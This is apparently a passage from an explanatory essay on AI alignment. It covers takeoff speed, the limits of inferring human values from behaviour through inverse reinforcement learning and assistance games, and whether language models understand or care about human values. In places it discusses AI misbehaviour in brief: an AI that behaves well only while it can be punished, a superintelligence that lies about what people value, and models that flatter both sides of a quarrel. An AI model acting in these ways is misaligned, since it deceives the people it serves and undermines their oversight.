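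Making many attempts can also backfire in a negotiation. Suppose a buyer wants to know the lowest price a seller will accept. If she makes 37 offers, the seller learns how badly she wants the deal and raises his price. It would help her more to ask a good question or to know that he has to sell by Friday. Managers have the same difficulty, because a worker who is thinking of leaving may have good reason to hide it. In such cases the AI has too little evidence and the person reacts to being read, and more computing power solves neither problem.

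The argument from social lag is therefore more convincing for managing and negotiating than for persuasion. But people can do the parts of a job that AI does badly. A human sales manager can visit clients while AI writes the proposals, so AI can be useful long before it understands clients well. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives this as a reason to expect AI's economic value to grow smoothly even if its abilities don't. However, the work left to people continues at human speed.

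Better social skill also wouldn't remove every delay. Yudkowsky noted in the 2021 debate that researchers could already design a vaccine in about a day, and blamed bureaucracy for the remaining delay. A socially skilled AI would still have to wait for clinical trials. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect that politics and regulation could greatly slow the use of AI, even if its research ability improved rapidly. Some of these delays are deliberate, and an AI that understood officials perfectly might still fail to change their minds.

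### How much computation would a lighter load save?

Byrnes comes closest to the argument from a lighter load. He suggests that AI could improve on the human brain by, among other things, being interested in ideas and getting things done rather than in "status and gossip". But that claim is about what a mind pays attention to, not how much of the brain handles social life.

The premise that social life takes up much of the brain is shaky, because the evidence that social life caused human brains to grow is weak. Brains are also hard to divide into social and technical parts. A chemist uses memory and language both to follow office politics and to plan an experiment, so she would still need more than half her brain if she ignored her colleagues.

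Even if the premise were true, the saving would be modest compared with the pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, while the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3 times. Together these multiply developers' effective computation by about 10 each year. At that rate, leaving out the computation that serves social life would save about four months of progress if it made up half of the brain's total, and a year if it made up nine-tenths.

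A saving of this kind brings takeoff forward, because expert-level AI arrives earlier if it needs half as much computation. Later improvements may be just as hard to find, but takeoff would still speed up somewhat because developers could run twice as many copies on the same chips. Those copies would have to share the computing power available for experiments, which would limit the speedup.

Today's leading systems are a poor test of the argument because their training data covers social life. Language models learn from novels, debates and advice columns as well as from mathematics and code. If they are still better at programming than at understanding people, the most likely reason is that programs are easier to check. That would support a weaker version of the argument, in which technical skill can advance ahead of social skill even if AI saves no computation by neglecting people.

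### How far to change an estimate

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a takeoff lasting less than a year. If they took the leap from chimpanzees to humans at face value, they might judge it twice as likely in a world where AI improves suddenly as in one where it improves gradually, which would raise their estimate to 33%. A ratio of about 1.2 seems more reasonable once they allow for culture and for evolution's inability to look ahead, and that would raise the estimate to only 23%. These ratios are judgements, but it is hard to justify a large change from a single case that differs from AI in so many ways.

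Byrnes's scenario depends mostly on whether language models stall and whether a much simpler method exists. How hard it is to read intentions should hardly change anyone's estimate of either, or of when AI research will start to accelerate by itself. Better evidence about that timing is how much each gain in capability speeds up research and how often people still have to step in.

The difficulty of inferring what others intend matters more for how long a laboratory breakthrough takes to have effects elsewhere. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy as soon as it can do expert technical work should push that forecast later, particularly for work that depends on trust, private information or bargaining. The forecast should move much less for campaigning, fundraising and similar work done by text, where AI already persuades people better than experts do without needing to know much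 about them.

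## Can human values be recovered from observed behaviour?

An AI can persuade people while knowing little about them, but to act on their behalf it needs some idea of what they want. A person's present intention is a poor guide to this, but an AI that watched her for years would have much more evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer what a person cares about from a record of behaviour like this.

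### From behaviour back to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns as much as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the simplest case, the observer knows everything a person does and assumes that she always chooses the best option. The method then works roughly like this:

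1. List the situations she can be in (the states), what she can do in each one, and where each action is likely to lead.
2. Write down what she does in every state. This is her policy.
3. Propose a reward for each state.
4. Work out how much reward she would collect in the long run by following her policy. Later rewards count for less, and a discount factor γ (gamma) sets how much less. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward tomorrow is worth 90% of the same reward today.
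5. Check whether any other action would lead to better states on average. If so, she would have taken it, so reject the proposed reward.
6. Choose one of the rewards that pass.

The check in step 5 amounts to a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly, so the observer doesn't have to try rewards one at a time. But many different rewards pass the check. Suppose a walker can go to a café, a library or a park, all equally far away, and always goes to the café. Her second choice could be the library or the park. She may also value all three at zero, in which case the café is as good a choice as any other. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes her behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the observer still has no evidence about whether to take her to the library or the park when the café is closed.

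A walker who sometimes chose places she liked less would reveal more about her preferences. If she goes to the café 70% of the time, the library 20% and the park 10%, an observer who treats her as Boltzmann-rational can infer that she prefers the library to the park, and by how much. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes a reward easier to infer, as long as the observer knows the kind of irrationality.

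### The woman who presses snooze

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function together with a planner. The planner turns her reward function into behaviour, so it includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

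For example, a woman sets her alarm for six every evening. Every morning she presses snooze and sleeps until seven. These explanations all fit:

| | How she chooses | What she values | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | Setting the alarm and pressing snooze | Leave her alone |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Leaving the alarm off, and getting up if it rings | Turn the alarm off |
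| Rote | Follows a routine, whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything |
| Weak-willed | Plans well in the evening, gives in to comfort in the morning | Being up at six | Get her out of bed |
| Weak-willed, reversed | Treats what she least wants as what she most wants, then acts like the weak-willed woman | Not being up at six | Turn the alarm off |

In the rational explanation, setting the alarm and pressing snooze each have a reward of 1, and the alternatives have a reward of 0. In the anti-rational explanation, each 1 becomes −1 and she picks the option with the lowest reward. In the rote explanation, every reward is 0 and the planner contains a list of what she does.

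Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. More observations don't help, because the result holds even if the observer can already predict everything the agent does.

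Because the observed behaviour rules out no reward function, an AI that acts anyway can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far the AI's results fall short of the best possible. Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible for any behaviour and any reward function. The AI can't rule out that this reward function is the human's.

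### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't pick out the right explanation here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other to get the behaviour. An explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
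2. The rational, anti-rational and rote explanations each consist of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. The weak-willed explanation and its reverse are therefore about equally long.
4. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to be longer, because it also contains a detailed account of when and how far the person departs from her aims.

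The argument depends on a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. The claim that a reasonable explanation has to be longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the strange details of human bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that the same person may change her mind when someone argues with her or asks the questions in a different order. The behaviour therefore probably doesn't contain all the information that a reasonable explanation needs.

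Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a woman who wants to be up at six from one who wants the opposite.

### Assumptions from outside the data

Yet almost anybody who heard about the alarm would say that she wants to get up and finds it hard. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. An AI could use these assumptions too, whether its designers supply them or it learns them from what people write about one another.

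The perverse explanations may not matter in practice, because a mild assumption gets rid of them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) propose assuming that people are close to optimal, which rules out the explanation that they always take the worst option.

But assuming that people nearly always do what is best for them makes another problem worse, because an AI will then tend to mistake their regular failings for their wishes. The rational explanation, that the woman enjoys hearing her alarm and going back to sleep, fits this assumption best because it treats none of her behaviour as a mistake.

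Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work, but an observer that allows only for random error can't tell whether he did that or overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer with the wrong theory of his bias may do worse. If it thinks he cares too much about short-term pleasure, it may conclude that he enjoys writing all night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

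The doubt about perverse explanations is therefore justified, and nobody needs to worry that an AI will conclude that people always pursue the opposite of what they want. It is harder to choose between ordinary explanations that interpret most of a person's life the same way but differ on which of her habits are mistakes.

### Mistakes and aims

Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how she would answer any question. The problem is to work out a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

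In most of machine learning, a model is better if it predicts more accurately. A perfectly accurate model of the woman with the alarm predicts that she will press snooze, and an AI that imitated her perfectly would press it too. To make better decisions than she does, the AI has to know which parts of her behaviour reflect her aims and which are mistakes. It can't learn this from predictive accuracy, because she presses snooze just as predictably in either case.

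Random mistakes are much easier to allow for than systematic ones. If a chess player makes a different blunder in each game, an observer with enough games can see what she is usually trying to do, and play better by leaving out the blunders. Systematic mistakes recur, so they look like preferences. Christiano doubts that anyone can list them all, because human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction rather than for any goal people would endorse. He thinks a full account of human imperfections may be as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer.

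He accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. His argument applies to tasks like designing a city or running a company, where an AI would be most useful if it could do better than people. One commenter suggests that when a preference is unclear, the AI could leave people as much freedom of choice as possible instead of guessing. This would probably prevent some bad mistakes, but a city planner can't keep every option open and has to know which ones people care about.

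### When the situation changes

Even an observer with the right model of how people choose may not learn enough to recover their values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what remains undetermined when the model is right and the data are unlimited. It covers three models: one in which people always choose the best option, the Boltzmann-rational model, and maximal causal entropy, in which people balance earning reward against acting as randomly as possible.

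If people always choose the best option, all the rewards that fit their behaviour agree on what is best but may disagree about everything else, as with the library and the park. Under the other two models, all the rewards that fit rank every possible policy in the same order, so it doesn't matter which one the AI picks. This holds only if the AI uses the reward in exactly the situation where it learned that reward.

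Suppose a woman walks home through the market, where she has an even chance of meeting a neighbour. If she likes him, meeting him is worth 10 to her and missing him is worth nothing. If she dislikes him, the values are reversed. The walk is worth 5 on average in both cases, so she takes it equally often. Then a helpful AI arranges for the neighbour to be there every day, which makes the walk worth 10 if she likes him and nothing if she doesn't.

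A less obvious ambiguity involves the discount factor. Give each state s a score Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to a new state s′ by

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change, called potential shaping, has no effect on a person's choices. Suppose a hotel has a score of 10, everywhere else has a score of 0, and γ is 0.9 per day. Arriving at the hotel adds a reward of 9, and leaving the next day subtracts 10, which is equivalent to subtracting 9 on the day she arrives. The two cancel, so the observer can't tell whether these extra rewards are part of what she cares about. If an AI plans with the same rewards but a γ of 0.5, the penalty for leaving counts as only 5, so the hotel seems to offer a net gain of 4 and the AI might send her there for no reason.

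Skalse and Abate prove that after any change, however small, in the discount factor or in where actions are likely to lead, the reward functions that fitted an agent's old behaviour include some that differ from each other as much as two reward functions can. For the discount factor, this requires that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens. This is a worst-case result, and an observer with sensible expectations might never choose one of the bad candidates.

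Data from several environments also reduce the ambiguity, as Haoyang Cao and colleagues show in work cited by Skalse and Abate. In the market example, the observer could see which way the woman walks during a week when the neighbour is on holiday. If there is no such week, the AI can still work out how uncertain it should be. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that behaviour may leave an agent's view of how the world works undetermined, and studies which actions the agent might take in a new situation. An AI that found many possible actions could ask before it acted.

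### When the model of people is wrong

Real people don't fit any of the three models exactly. Skalse and Abate therefore also work out which errors each model tolerates, meaning that the observer still ends up with a reward that is good enough:

| Model the observer assumes | If the AI needs only the best policy | If it needs the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best option | No errors | No errors |
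| Boltzmann-rational | People may err in any way, if they still choose the best action most often in every state | The wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | The wrong amount of randomness |

With unlimited data, a wrong β only multiplies every reward by the same number, which doesn't change any decision. Overestimating β causes harm when data are scarce.

If the AI needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model is fairly robust to human error. A person can be forgetful, moody or clumsy, provided that she chooses correctly more often than she makes any particular mistake. The model fails when someone makes the same mistake consistently, like the weak-willed woman who presses snooze every morning, and these systematic mistakes are the ones that worry Christiano.

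None of the models guarantees good results if the observer is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor or about where her actions lead. In the worst case, a tiny error in either makes the inferred reward function almost unrelated to hers. This is worrying because people don't seem to have a single discount factor. As Shah and colleagues describe, most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the 30 days are up, some of them take the $100 instead of waiting another day.

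Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do construct a bad case, in which a person's behaviour is extremely close to the observer's model but the inferred reward is far from the truth. To get this result, they let the person deviate from the model at precisely the actions the observer happens to see. Real biases are unlikely to be so unlucky. Under a further condition, they prove that

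average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, but many natural biases seem to satisfy it.

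The researchers tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about controlling events, or still learning the task. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that expected nearly perfect flying misjudged the pad's position. The estimates improved as the researchers made the observer's model more like the real players, and the researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

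The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what people might want. In Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer only one number. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the behaviour, which excludes cases like the neighbour in the market. Skalse and Abate allow people to care about anything, and look for the worst case. An AI that could safely narrow down what people might care about would be closer to the optimistic results, but the narrowing would be another assumption from outside the data.

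For ordinary biases, having the wrong model of a person seems to matter more than how irrational she is. *Human irrationality* found that the harm from wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes it can see both concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

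### Learning how people go wrong

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. One version of their method works like this:

1. Find some tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants.
2. Train a neural network to predict her behaviour in these tasks from her reward. The network should pick up her biases along the way.
3. Go to a task where her reward is unknown. Keep the network fixed, and adjust the reward until the network predicts what she does.

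In another version, the observer knows none of her rewards and starts by assuming she is close to optimal. The idea was tested on simulated people in a simple navigation task. Some took too many risks, some were too cautious, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one.

Shah and colleagues found that learning a person's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But their neural network planned less accurately than an exact planning program, and this loss outweighed the gain. They expected their method to improve as such networks did, and a modestly superhuman AI should be able to model planning much better than a network from 2019. The AI would still need tasks where somebody already knew what the person wanted. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so what the AI learned from watching someone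 shop might not apply to how she chooses a career.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. Someone who walks to a shop that closed last month may have forgotten that it closed, but an observer who doesn't allow for this might think she likes the walk. The method infers hidden features of a person's memory from her actions, by keeping many guesses about those features and reweighting them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did for goals. It assumes that the observer and the model of the person both have the true rules of the environment, and its model of memory is probably too simple to describe real people.

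Other methods lower β for judgements that are likely to be poor. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes some based on how long people spend on a question or how hard it seems. But the AI can't learn from a lower β what the person would have said without the bias.

Computing a reward function from observed behaviour is becoming easier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the problem to routine machine-learning tasks. If people don't choose the way the method assumes, it still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the one they are pursuing.

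### Asking instead of watching

So far the observer has only watched. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both players score according to the person's reward function, but at the start only she knows what it is. Researchers now call this an assistance game. A typical round goes like this:

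1. The robot has a probability for each thing the person might want.
2. She does something, which may include answering a question or correcting the robot.
3. The robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using its model of how she chooses.
4. The robot acts, either to help her directly or to learn more first.

Because the person and the robot share an aim, she has a reason to teach it, and it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. One question can provide evidence that might take years to gather by observation. The robot could ask the walker where she would go if the café were closed, or ask the other woman whether she likes her neighbour.

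But to interpret an answer, the robot still needs a model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what the robot should learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If she puts a cup on a shelf, she may just be putting it away, or she may be showing the robot where all the cups go.

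The woman with the alarm is a harder case. Suppose the AI thinks she is equally likely to want to get up at six or to sleep until seven. It asks her in the evening, and she tells it to wake her at six. It asks again at six, and she tells it to go away. What it should conclude depends on how reliable it thinks each answer is:

| Evening answer | Morning answer | Probability that she wants to get up |
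|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 90% reliable | 50% |
| 90% reliable | 60% reliable | 86% |
| 60% reliable | 90% reliable | 14% |

Asking her every day for a year wouldn't settle which row is right, because she would give the same two answers each time. The AI could ask her which answer to trust, but it would have to choose when to ask, and the timing could affect her reply.

Other assistance games also build in assumptions about the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a version in which both players know the model linking her tastes to her choices. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows her preferences to change between rounds, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to help her if her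 preferences can respond to what happens during the game. Real preferences do respond in this way. For example, someone whose AI chooses all her music may come to like what it chooses.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the robot assumes a person has a utility function, even if it is uncertain which one. A utility function, like a reward function, puts a number on how much she values each outcome. The woman with the alarm may have no settled view about sleep and early rising. She may really want one thing at night and another in the morning. If so, the robot will keep trying to infer a utility function that doesn't exist, and may become more confident over time.

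Assistance games are still useful despite this objection, because many wishes are clear enough. If someone asks for a quiet hotel near the station, an AI can learn what she means from a few questions. The objection matters more when the AI must choose between things she has never compared, or between what she wants now and what she will want later.

### Which errors shrink

A more capable AI should handle the computation more easily. It should also get better at predicting what people do, and in the process correct many of its errors about them. If it wrongly thinks that someone plans far ahead, for example, that person will eventually do something it didn't expect.

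Ambiguity that depends on the situation should shrink too, because the AI might notice the week when the neighbour is away, or think to ask about him. But it can't test every situation. Nobody can observe how people would choose in a city that doesn't exist yet, and the people themselves may not know what they would choose.

The division between mistakes and aims is different, because explanations that differ only in this way predict the same behaviour everywhere. Even a more capable AI would have to assume which behaviour reflects what a person really wants. It could adopt the assumptions that people already use. If the woman regrets her late starts every afternoon, says in the evening that she wants to get up, and has friends who say the same, most people would accept that she does. A capable AI could gather such evidence and apply this human standard more consistently than people do, but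 it couldn't discover from behaviour alone whether the standard was right. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about gambling or working every weekend, it would have to take a side or leave the matter to the person concerned.

The errors that remain may also do more harm as the AI becomes more capable. The woman's past behaviour is a good guide to what she would like when the AI only suggests a way home, because this changes little in her life. It is a much weaker guide in the situations an AI could create by changing who is at the market or redesigning the market.

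## Do language models already know what people value, and is knowing enough?

If the woman who presses snooze every morning writes in her diary "overslept again, furious with myself", a reader learns that she considers the extra hour in bed a mistake, which nobody could tell just from watching her press snooze. People's writing is full of such remarks. People explain their actions, admit mistakes, make excuses, and praise or blame one another. These remarks show which habits they consider failings and which they would defend.

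An AI that learns from millions of diaries, novels and advice columns also learns how people usually interpret one another. Text therefore supplies some of the assumptions about human rationality that an observer lacks when it sees only what people do. It doesn't prove those assumptions, because keeping a diary is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies.

Sotala describes how language systems had begun to learn human concepts by 2013 without anyone programming them in. A system that has to tell valid sentences from invalid ones should accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne". It gives each word a position in a many-dimensional space, and one direction in that space comes to represent gender, so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". When researchers placed pictures in the same space,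 a system that had not been trained on pictures of cats put them near the word "cat".

Sotala considers the objection that it is unsurprising that these systems divide up the world as humans do, because they learned from human sentences. This is a good objection to the claim that every intelligent machine will share our concepts. But an AI that has to know what people mean by "fair" or "rude" should learn the human concepts.

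Text also leaves a lot out, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, give the example of asking a friend for coffee. You don't have to tell the friend not to bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger. They also quote an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant.

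### Could a clever AI misread a simple request?

Early warnings about AI often featured a machine that carried out an instruction with appalling results. In one described by Gary Marcus in the *New Yorker*, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, finds a "glaring inconsistency" in such stories, because the machine is too clever for anyone to stop, yet it believes that being kind to people could mean doing something violently against their will.

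Loosemore thinks these stories assume a machine that can't doubt its conclusions. Any intelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to stop searching before it has considered everything. If its programmers told it that the drip was a mistake, it would have every reason to think they might be right, so the story works only if it answers that it doesn't care.

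He contrasts this machine with one that balances a very large number of weak constraints at once, as he thinks the brain does. In that design, no single badly worded goal could override everything else the system knows. He points out that nobody has built a rigid machine with human-level intelligence, whereas about seven billion people were examples of the other kind.

Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a system that works out what its designers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly". He compares it with people, who know that evolution shaped sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Rob Bensinger, who like Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added that programmers have to give the AI its goal before it is clever enough to understand what they meant. By the time it does understand, it is already pursuing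 the goal they wrote.

Loosemore and Soares were largely talking about different machines. Loosemore meant one that has to interpret a request in ordinary language, and such a machine would have to be very stupid to choose the drip. Soares meant one whose goal is a formula in its code. That machine could understand the programmers' complaint perfectly and still have no reason to act on it, so "I don't care" would not be a contradiction. Loosemore's claim that an unsafe AI would notice the conflict and repair itself works only if its goal is already to do what its programmers intended.

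In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala comes to agree with much of Loosemore's criticism. He imagines programmers who test an AI by asking it to put a red block on a green one, then turn off the lights, then write a sonnet. The AI needs context to interpret each request. An AI bad enough at context to choose the dopamine drip would probably have written a sonnet when asked to move the block, and nobody would have trusted it with anything important.

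However, Sotala separates two claims that the warnings had treated as one. The first is that an AI can harm people without hating them, because it doesn't care about something they care about, as when builders pave over an ants' nest. He thinks most people would accept this. The second is that it is very hard to make an AI care about human values in the right way, even if its designers try. The stories about genies and drips support only the first claim. He defends a weaker version of the second, that values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

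One of Sotala's reasons comes from a conversation with someone who reported having no emotional empathy. Until quite late in life, this person thought that people who were hurt cried deliberately, to get sympathy. The mistake hadn't stopped them from being charismatic and socially successful. An AI could also behave well throughout training while misunderstanding why people act as they do, and the error might show only in situations the training didn't cover. Sotala also suggests that some people behave decently mainly because others hold them to account. An AI that learned good behaviour for the same reason might drop it once nobody could punish it.

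The researcher Ben Goertzel expects the opposite. He thinks an AI would very probably come to act on human values if people taught it those values consistently, in real situations, as it grew to human-level intelligence. When Sotala was writing, neither side had a system that could test its prediction.

### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But he claimed they had also expected it to be hard to produce a usable function that rates how good or bad any outcome is, which is something between understanding what people value and caring about it. A superintelligence might know what people value but lie about it or keep quiet, and then its knowledge wouldn't help anyone specify a machine's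 goals.

Barnett cites a story by Yudkowsky in which someone uses a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building. The wish specifies only that she should end up far from the centre of the building, so the device may throw her out. The wish would also have to include her health and everything else that matters. Barnett argues that people can now ask a language model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He adds, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value."

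Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He calls accurate prediction "theoretically straightforward" and shaping what an AI prefers "theoretically hard". He says the wish for the mother's rescue was meant to show how much complexity has to get into the AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting it into the AI's predictions.

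| What the AI has to do | Barnett | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what people would approve of | A superintelligence could always do this | The same |
| Give people a usable judgement of what is good | MIRI expected this to be hard, and GPT-4 comes close | Doesn't touch the hard part |
| Pursue what is good, even when it is far more capable than people | Still unsolved | The hard part |

Much of the argument was about what MIRI had said years earlier, and Barnett has some evidence on his side. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because its instructions left out most of what Mickey cared about, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and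 Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good at language so early. But none of this shows that they thought good answers would be enough.

A more useful disagreement is whether a model's judgement helps to build a safe AI. One participant summarised Barnett's side as saying that the goal no longer has to be complicated, because a short program can "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another replied that a program to phone a random person and ask them would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Defenders of Barnett answered that the person would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the situation, while a language model could be part of the AI and share all its knowledge.

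This answer seems right but incomplete. Soares worried in 2015 that a system learning values from examples might spend a week asking its operators about wind patterns before it asked whether happy people need to have brains. A language model already knows which of these matters, so it could at least ask better questions. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* similarly accepts that understanding doesn't produce motivation, but suggests that designers could direct an AI's motivation toward a concept it has already learned, such as human flourishing.

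One commenter pointed out, though, that as an AI's picture of the world improves, it also takes less information to specify other goals, including ones that people would hate. Training therefore has to favour the good goal over bad ones that would produce the same behaviour during training. Another commenter in the thread, from MIRI's side, argued that designers should want a powerful AI to be ready to accept correction and to limit its side effects, but that humans don't have these values, so they aren't in the training text. A third commenter objected that people discuss both ideas at length, which is true, although reading about a value is different from seeing people live by it.

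A year later Barnett restated his point as a claim about behaviour. He argued that language models usually do what their users mean, rather than following instructions so literally that the results are disastrous. Researchers can test this claim, and it bears on motivation more directly than his original argument did, because it concerns what models do as well as what they can say.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that today's models learn what people mean by helpfulness and honesty very early, before they learn to pursue goals in the world. This reverses Bensinger's sequence, in which the goal comes before the understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares remain unpersuaded. Soares again turned to human evolution when the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website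 for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a few humanlike drives wouldn't lead a superintelligence to keep people flourishing, because flourishing people are rarely the most efficient means to anything else.

### Unstated wishes and moral judgements

Schneier doubts that AI even understands people well enough. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, he writes that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills". This is too strong for everyday requests, since a model asked for a birthday poem doesn't need every expectation spelled out. But models do much worse when they have to draw out a user's wishes over a conversation.

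*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with travel planning. Simulated users began with a vague request and revealed their preferences gradually and indirectly, for example by mentioning a tight schedule instead of asking for a direct flight. On average, models' final suggestions satisfied all of a user's wishes only about 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. The users were language models, and real travellers might be more forthcoming or more confusing. Newer systems may also ask better questions. Still, the low scores suggest that the models missed information they could have got by asking.

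Models look better when the question is what people in general consider right. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and thoughtful than that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. But people who like advice may disagree with it after living with the consequences, and a model whose ratings correlate highly with the average can still disagree with any particular person.

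The correlation may also depend on familiar wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder et al., 2025) changed a word or two in some of these scenarios to give them a very different meaning. For instance, cutting off an old man's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. People's ratings shifted much more than the models' did. If a model judges a new situation by its resemblance to an old one, it will be least reliable when the two differ in ways that matter, which is also when its judgement is most needed.

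When people disagree, models tend to side with whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models both sides of the same moral conflict, in separate conversations. In 48% of cases, the models told both people they weren't in the wrong. Many people who describe a quarrel want to hear that they were right, so these answers could reflect skill at inferring intentions. But a model that tells each person what they want to hear hasn't told either of them what it knows about how others would judge them.

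Models also represent too narrow a range of opinion. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the respondents' preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. A model can do better if the people who disagree tell it what they think. In experiments by Tessler and colleagues (*Science*, 2024), an AI read the opinions of each member of a small group in Britain, drafted a joint statement and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

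### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

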